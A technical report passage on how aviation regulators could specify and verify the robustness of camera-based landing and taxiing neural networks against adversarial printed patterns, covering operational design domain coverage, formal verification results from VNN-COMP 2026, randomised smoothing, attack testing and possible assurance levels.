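*With the aircraft inside its ODD and between 2,500 m and 280 m from the runway threshold, no flat printed sheet of up to 40 m², lying on the ground within 150 m of the threshold, shall make the displayed sideways position wrong by more than 9 m for longer than 2 seconds without a warning.*

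The distances come from the final part of the approach in *LARD 2.0*. The 9 m is half the 18 m an aircraft had to spare on each side in the earlier security example. The 150 m and the 2 seconds are invented.

The draft covers every printed pattern, so it doesn't need a measure of how misleading a pattern is. It still leaves several gaps.

| Gap | Example | Possible amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Several sheets | Ten sheets of 40 m² each | Limit the total area |
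| Other locations | A farm roof 400 m from the threshold | Include all the ground the camera can see |
| Other methods | A laser, a projector or a raised object | Add limits for light and for objects above the ground |
| Leaving the ODD | A sheet that hides a runway corner | Judge the ODD by the scene without the sheet |
| Vertical errors | Guidance that is 15 m too low | Add a separate limit on height |
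| Brief errors | A 30 m error that lasts 1.9 seconds and keeps returning | Limit the largest error and the total time |
| Loss of guidance | A sheet that triggers a warning on every approach | Limit how often the system may become unavailable |

The easiest gap to overlook arises when the attack itself takes the scene outside the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines an ODD for runway detection that requires clear daylight, no fog and a fully visible runway. If an attacker hid one corner, the runway would no longer be fully visible, and an applicant could claim that the requirement didn't apply. The amendment prevents this, but the applicant could still fairly object to a sheet that hides too much of the runway for any system to work out its position.

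At 2,500 m, a camera with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip of ground about 2.9 km wide, but the draft covers at most 300 m of it. Extending the requirement to the whole strip would include land that no airport inspects, where an attacker could cover much more than 40 m². The regulator might need to set a small area limit near the runway and a larger one further away.

Height errors matter because the aircraft is already low. On a 3-degree path to a point 305 m beyond the threshold, an aircraft 280 m from the threshold is about 31 m up. Guidance 15 m too low would put it at about half that height but still satisfy the draft's sideways limit.

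The 9 m would be the easiest to defend, because it follows from the width of the runway and the aircraft. The 40 m² depends on an assumption about the attacker but can be explained clearly. The 150 m needs support from airport layouts and inspection practices, and the 2 seconds needs support from simulator trials with crews. Such support may be enough for a regulator willing to use judgement, as the FAA was when it set the 300-joule limit for cockpit doors.

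Traffic detection would need a different requirement, since an attacker may control the whole surface of a drone. At 1 km, a drone 1 m across is less than 4 pixels wide in the 4,096-pixel camera, which leaves almost no room for a detailed pattern. A light aircraft with a 10 m wingspan is about 35 pixels wide at that distance. The regulator could therefore require the system to detect any traffic above a minimum size and contrast at a given distance, whatever is painted on it.

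### Covering the operational design domain

The sample requirement applies throughout the ODD, so the applicant also needs a way to show that its tests cover the whole ODD. Under LM-02 in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the applicant chooses the robustness metric and level, but these don't determine how many starting conditions it must test.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that engineers combine related parameters, work out how the rest depend on each other, and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then divide each parameter into ranges and check that at least one test falls into every remaining combination of ranges. This check is stricter than covering all pairs of parameters.

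They tried the procedure on a collision-avoidance system with five inputs, none of which is an image.

| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 |
| After fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice | 192,000 |
| After removing harmless or unreachable encounters | 76,416 |
| Remaining combinations with at least one existing test | 2,001 (2.62%) |

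One of the rules for removing encounters uses the time τ left until the aircraft are closest. With a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, the largest height difference that still matters is

**the smaller of 1,500 ft and 100 ft + (53.3 ft/s × τ)**

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 feet, so engineers can skip encounters in which the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart. The rule comes from the aircraft's physical limits and doesn't depend on how often such encounters occur.

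Stefani and colleagues' other rule, which removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, is less secure because an aircraft with enough time left could reverse its climb or descent. Most of the reduction came from fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice. Real aircraft climb and descend, so the remaining 76,416 combinations don't cover every dangerous encounter the full system would face.

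A large dataset can test the same conditions repeatedly and miss most of the others. The researchers' existing data, about 1.97 million rows, covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations. The procedure lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

For a landing camera, the number of combinations grows much faster. Six parameters describe the aircraft's position and orientation, and dividing each into ten ranges gives a million combinations. *LARD 2.0* planned 30 poses for each of about 980 runways, which could cover at most about 3% of these combinations. Adding visibility, two angles for the sun and the camera's brightness setting gives ten billion combinations. Testing each one once, at 1,000 images a second, would take about 116 days. Adding five parameters for a sheet's position, direction, length and width would extend the testing to about 32,000 years,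 without varying the printed pattern.

Engineers could group parameters or use wider ranges, but Stefani and colleagues leave a demonstration on a large ODD to future work. They also stress that testing a combination of conditions once does not show that the system works correctly throughout those conditions.

A perturbation bound can help close the gaps between tests. To cover roll angles from −10 to +10 degrees, an applicant could start from four images at −7.5, −2.5, +2.5 and +7.5 degrees and prove that the detector works for every roll within 2.5 degrees of each. Together, the proofs would cover the whole range for that scene. The bound would then have a clear operational purpose, and the spacing of the tests would determine its size.

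## Whether compliance could be demonstrated

If the authority and the applicant agree on a limit to how much the input may be altered, whether in square metres of printed sheet or in steps of pixel value, the applicant then needs evidence that the system stays within its error tolerance for every alteration within that limit. The applicant could offer a mathematical proof, a statistical guarantee obtained by adding noise to the image, or the results of attempts to fool the system.

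| Evidence | What engineers do | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Calculate limits on the output for a whole set of altered images | No alteration in the set causes an unacceptable error, for that starting image |
| Randomised smoothing | Run the network on many noisy copies of the image and combine the answers | The same for the combined answer, with a stated confidence and up to a limited size of alteration |
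| Attack testing | Search for an alteration that causes an unacceptable error | This search did not find one |

### A proof by intervals

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a tiny network with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

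**h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)**

**h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)**

**margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3**

The network's answer is right as long as the margin is above zero. The original image has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the bound lets an attacker move each value by 0.1. So x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The simplest method of proof, interval propagation, carries these ranges through the network:

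1. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 is at least 0 and at most 0.4, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1.

The proof fails because the lower limit on the margin is −0.1, although no altered image has that margin. An attacker would need h₁ to be zero and h₂ to be 0.4 in the same image, but the first requires x₁ = 0.5 and the second requires x₁ = 0.7. Interval propagation does not account for both neurons receiving the same pixels.

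A method that keeps the formulas gives a tighter bound. Neither ReLU has a negative input here, so both can be left out, and the margin becomes (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) + 0.3 = 1.1 − 2x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.5, the true minimum is +0.1, so the network is robust at this image. A failed interval proof is therefore weak evidence of a real weakness. In a deep network, the intervals' excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

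### Why exact answers are expensive

The formulas were easy to combine because both neurons stayed on. If x₁ can fall to 0.4, either neuron can receive a negative number and switch off. An exact method then has to account for each combination of on and off.

| h₁ | h₂ | Margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1.1 − 2x₂ | 0.1 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ + 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Off | On | 1.1 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 |
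| Off | Off | 0.3 | 0.3 (possible only at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4) |

The smallest value is still 0.1, so the proof succeeds. With k undecided neurons, there can be 2ᵏ combinations. Fifty such neurons give about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million a second. Modern tools avoid most of this work by using "branch and bound". They quickly calculate a limit for a large group of combinations, and split the group only if the limit is too loose to show whether the property holds.

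Engineers can also split the input ranges. In the original example, dividing the range of x₁ into four equal parts raises the interval limit from −0.1 to +0.05, which is enough for a proof. This works well for a handful of inputs, but halving the range of every value in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

Developers of verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems. Each problem consists of a neural network, a property and a time limit, and a tool settles it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports these results, among others.

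| Network | Parameters | Input values | Problems settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Taxiing controller with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
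| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |

The number of parameters matters less than the number of inputs an attacker can change. Several tools settled every problem for the lattice networks, the largest of which has 67 million parameters, although many of its weights are zero. Checking small systems has also become faster. The original checks of the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check.

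Collins Aerospace contributed the component-life problems as a realistic example for future avionics. In its robustness problems, between 2 and 16 sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. These problems are much easier than ones in which every pixel in a picture can change.

The organisers' contributors removed the easiest photograph problems, so those that remain are not a random sample. A separate set of results in the same report covers 10,000 test images for each of six networks, which their developer had trained to make proofs easier. The table shows four of these networks. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each image.

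| Photographs and limit on each pixel value | Right on ordinary images | Proved right for every allowed change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 classes, 2 steps, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 classes, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 200 classes, 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

With a limit of 8 steps, which is common in research, this network's robust accuracy (the share of images it gets right under every allowed change) is between 35.5% and 36.8%. Its developer considered the networks state of the art among those built so that their robustness could be proved. A runway has a simpler and more regular shape than the subjects of these photographs, so a runway network might do better, but a landing system could hardly use one with robust accuracy near 35%. The 57.2% also reflects the ordinary accuracy lost through robust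 training.

Undecided images can make it impossible to compare two designs. In the 2-step tests, the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the ordinary network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust. Across all six networks, the tool spent the equivalent of about 35 days on images it failed to settle. An authority would have to say in advance whether an undecided image counts as a failure. Otherwise, an applicant could improve its result by giving the tool less time.

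Verification may soon be faster, but halving the running time helps little when the number of combinations doubles with each undecided neuron. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a claim by the developers of α,β-CROWN that a new technique can cut running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

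### Proofs about runways and taxiways

The taxiing problems in the 2026 competition look like the best evidence for aircraft vision, since nine of the thirteen tools settled all 60 within time limits that averaged 15 minutes. The verified network combines the controller with a second network that generates images of the taxiway. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that change the appearance of the scene.

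This arrangement allows a proof to cover whole ranges of positions, but only for pictures the generator can produce. If the generator's training images didn't include printed sheets beside the taxiway, the proof is unlikely to cover them. The applicant would also have to show that the generated pictures match what the real camera records.

In their landing study, Santa Cruz and Shoukry supplied the missing link between aircraft position and camera image by building a model of it into the network. This let them turn a claim about the whole landing into several ordinary robustness problems, which existing tools can handle. According to *LARD 2.0*, Kouvaros et al. also provided robustness guarantees for networks that find the key points used to estimate an aircraft's pose.

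Real pictures allow narrower claims. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) set 100 local robustness problems for each of two taxiing networks that estimate distance to the centreline from a shrunken grey-scale picture. Each problem concerned the network's estimate for inputs close to one particular picture.

Elboher and colleagues found that Airbus's taxiing classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This is to be expected because noise can change every pixel value independently, while a brightness change moves them all together. They also avoided nearly 60% of the calls to the verification tool, because a classifier that withstands one level of noise must withstand all lower levels, and one that fails at that level must fail at all higher ones. With ten levels, an engineer who starts in the middle and keeps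 halving the remaining range needs at most four checks.

Compliance with the sample requirement for a printed sheet would be much harder to prove. At 300 metres, a sheet the size of the runway marking in the earlier example covers about 288 pixels of the wider camera's picture, or 864 colour values. An attacker can print any pattern, so each value can range over much of the brightness scale instead of moving by 1, 2 or 8 steps. The applicant's proof would also need to cover each possible position of the sheet.

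Another approach starts from how the aircraft must behave and works back to the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies it to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network used for taxiing. Starting from the worst case for the network's estimates, the paper derives the conditions they must satisfy for the aircraft to stay near the centreline. This could give the regulator a well-founded limit on the network's error, but the applicant would still have to show that the network stays within it when someone alters the scene.

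### Whether the proof is right and covers the network that flies

Like other software, verification tools contain errors. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, but the leading tool also gave one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding system.

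A clean score in a competition is not enough for certification, because aviation normally expects applicants to qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues mention requiring each tool to output a proof that other software can check. This alternative is promising because the authority would then need confidence only in the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool.

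Rounding is another problem because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to leave room for rounding differences when engineers convert a trained model for an aircraft computer. If the tolerance is 9 metres and the trained model's largest error is 8.7 metres, the converted model can differ from the trained one by up to 0.3 metres and still meet the tolerance.

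Their method measures both errors on a dataset. Worst-case robustness would also require the 0.3 metres to hold for every altered image, including untested ones. The applicant could try to prove that, verify the converted network directly, or make both versions perform exactly the same rounded calculations. The last option is the strictest of the four levels of replication that Valot and colleagues define and places heavy demands on the software and hardware.

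### Randomised smoothing

This method treats the network as a closed box, so it avoids counting neurons. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the camera image and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation s, to every pixel value.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Output the most common answer, or the median if the answer is a number such as the position of a runway corner.

Let p be the share of all possible noisy copies on which the network gives the right answer, and suppose that p is above one half. The majority answer then remains right for every alteration shorter than

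**radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)**

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian function used earlier. The formula is the flat-boundary calculation in reverse. Among all networks with the same p, one with a flat decision boundary lets an attacker lower the share of right answers fastest. A guarantee that holds in that case therefore holds for any network.

Engineers can't test every possible noisy copy, so they calculate a lower limit for p from a sample. If the vision system gives the right answer for all n copies in the sample, the engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The last column assumes that the computer can process 1,000 copies a second.

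| Noisy copies, all right | Lower limit for p | Guaranteed radius | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5s | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5s | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2s | 10 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8s | 100 seconds |

The guarantee applies to the combined answer, so the aircraft has to fly with the smoothed system and do the extra computation. Engineers can use 100,000 copies per image on the ground and fewer in flight. With fewer copies, a close vote may go the wrong way by chance, so the system should give no answer when the vote is close. Even with 100 copies per frame, at ten frames a second, the network would have to run 1,000 times a second.

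Using three times as many copies lowers the chance that the guarantee is wrong from 0.1% to one in a billion, the figure used in aviation, while keeping the same radius.

The small radius is a more serious problem. Suppose s is 64 steps, a quarter of the brightness scale, which would hide the outline of a faint runway in noise. With 100,000 copies, the guaranteed radius is about 244 steps. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is only 0.6 steps per value. The guarantee would cover repainting one pixel from asphalt to runway marking, but not two, so a printed sheet that covers 288 pixels is far outside it.

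Smoothing works better when engineers can describe the change with a few parameters. *COMMIT* (2024) applies it to systems that combine several sensors, and calculates a lower limit on the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes around an object. The method divides the range of possible changes into small intervals, calculates a limit for each and keeps the lowest. This could suit a shift or rotation, but an arbitrary printed pattern has too many parameters.

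Some other statistical methods offer less protection than they appear to. Kaulen and colleagues describe a verification method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to calculate a range that should contain a new output with a stated probability. It can handle larger networks than exact methods can, but its guarantee depends on how the inputs are drawn, and an attacker doesn't draw them at random. In smoothing, by contrast, the probabilities come from noise the system itself adds, so the guarantee covers even the most harmful alteration within the radius.

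### What a failed attack proves

An attack test takes few resources and works on a system of any size. Engineers can run it on the complete chain of camera, network, tracker and monitor, using printed sheets. A single successful attack proves that the system does not meet the requirement, but even many failed attacks do not prove that it does, because the testers may have used the wrong attack.

A defence can make a standard attack fail without making the network robust. Suppose a designer rounds the pixel values coarsely before they enter the network. A slight change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so an attack that follows the slope of the error has no slope to follow. But an attacker can use a smooth approximation of the rounding to find a harmful direction, then apply a change large enough to survive the actual rounding. This helps explain how published defences could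 look strong to their designers and still be broken, by Delseny and colleagues' account, within weeks.

The 2026 competition allows a rough comparison between a simple attack and the best tools. One entry, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples using only projected gradient descent, the method Ford and colleagues used.

| Set of problems | Most counterexamples found by any tool | Found by the simple attack |
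|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 33 | 33 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 39 | 35 |
| Networks trained for easier proofs | 11 | 11 |
| Networks with hidden counterexamples | 45 | 0 |

On the photographs, the simple attack did nearly as well as far more elaborate tools. It found no counterexamples in the last set, whose designers had built it to defeat such attacks. An applicant's network probably wouldn't contain such well-hidden weaknesses by accident. But the attack also found no counterexamples when a network was robust, so an authority can't tell from that result whether a network is robust or has a hidden weakness.

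An authority could make attack tests more informative by having the test team first attack similar networks with known, planted weaknesses. The share of these weaknesses the team found would show how good its search was before it tested the real detector. The authority could also require full access to the network, a stated amount of computing time and attacks designed for the particular defence. The tests would still not prove that the detector could withstand worst-case inputs, because they would only support a judgement about how good the search was.

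### What EASA's research project concluded

EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis to carry out a two-year project on approving machine learning. Working as the MLEAP Consortium, they tested methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for aircraft damage, and collision avoidance. None of these cases involves a camera that guides an aircraft in flight.

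The consortium concluded that engineers can usually verify robustness and stability only locally, except in some systems with few inputs. It considered local verification enough for meaningful validation if applicants define the properties well.

| Purpose | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
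| Exploring corner cases | For very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | In combination with statistical tests |
| Limits on the outputs a system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large systems | Need human involvement | Feasible through sampling | Feasible locally |

These are assessments of suitability, not measured success rates. The consortium recommends combining methods and suggests that field trials and expert judgement may be acceptable for low-criticality applications. It found that most formal tools were still academic, though a few industrial ones were starting to appear. It reports that its experiments support the feasibility of EASA's stability and robustness requirements. Those requirements contain no perturbation bound, so this result doesn't show that an applicant could meet a worst-case requirement.

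### From chosen images to the whole operational design domain

To claim robustness throughout the ODD, the applicant also has to deal with all the images for which it has no local proof.

Combining proof with random sampling can help an applicant demonstrate compliance. If the applicant drew 3,000 images at random from those the aircraft will encounter, and proved the property for all of them, it could be 95% confident that the property holds for at least 99.9% of such images. The proofs would cover the worst alteration of each sampled image, but the share of all images with the property would still be an estimate.

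The remaining 0.1% could still matter a great deal. If the unprotected images all came from one of the roughly 980 runways in *LARD 2.0*, an attacker who identified that runway could target it. The 3,000 images must also be independent. Brat reports that a NASA team became far too confident in a classifier because neighbouring video frames made the test images very similar to the training images. The team responded by assigning whole blocks of video to either the training set or the test set and discarding the frames at the edges. For the same reason, a thousand frames from one approach provide little more evidence than a single scene.

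The alternative is to use enough local proofs to leave no gaps between them. The earlier example covered 20 degrees of roll with four proofs, each covering 2.5 degrees either way. That was optimistic, judging by competition problems on recognising indoor objects under camera movement. The best tools settled 99 of 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs, but the problems typically allowed the camera to rotate only 0.00025 degrees either way and move only a hundredth of a millimetre.

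At that spacing, covering 20 degrees would take 40,000 proofs for one scene. With the competition's average limit of about three and a half minutes per problem, the proofs could take up to 97 days. Covering a second angle would raise the number of proofs to 1.6 billion. The tools might handle wider steps than the competition required, but the steps would need to be thousands of times wider to make this practical for a whole approach.

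Applicants also have few examples to follow. *LARD 2.0* notes that studies of vision-based landing rarely describe their operational design domain (ODD) in detail, and without that description nobody can check whether a set of proofs covers the domain.

### What a regulator could accept today

No authority has published a scale of robustness evidence for learned vision systems. The table below is an inference from the results above and from EASA's current limits. It assumes that the bound includes printed sheets and that the applicant has met the ordinary accuracy and stability objectives.

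| Assurance level | Evidence that a regulator could reasonably accept now | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| E | No robustness evidence | Everything, but failure has no safety effect |
| D | Attack tests on the converted network, with published methods and a stated search effort | Resistance to any attack the tests missed |
| C | Attack tests by an independent team with full access, including tests of the complete system with printed sheets, plus local proofs for simple changes such as brightness and contrast | Resistance to untested patterns, and behaviour between the sampled images |
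| B | None yet for a camera network. Proof over the whole input range may be feasible for a network with a few inputs | For a camera network, robustness over the whole ODD |
| A | None yet for a camera network | The same |

The evidence for level C is the most debatable. A regulator could accept it more easily if the aircraft had an independent source of position, or if the pilot could land by eye. Without either, an undiscovered pattern could defeat the only available guidance, and the regulator would have good reason to refuse.

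The restriction at levels A and B matches current policy. Valot and colleagues describe both EASA's guidance and the draft of ED-324, the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, as limited to Major and Minor failure conditions. Even a complete proof for a small collision-avoidance network would therefore not be enough to get it approved at level B today. A large aeroplane's landing display, whose failure could be Hazardous, would be subject to the same limit and would also lack a workable proof.
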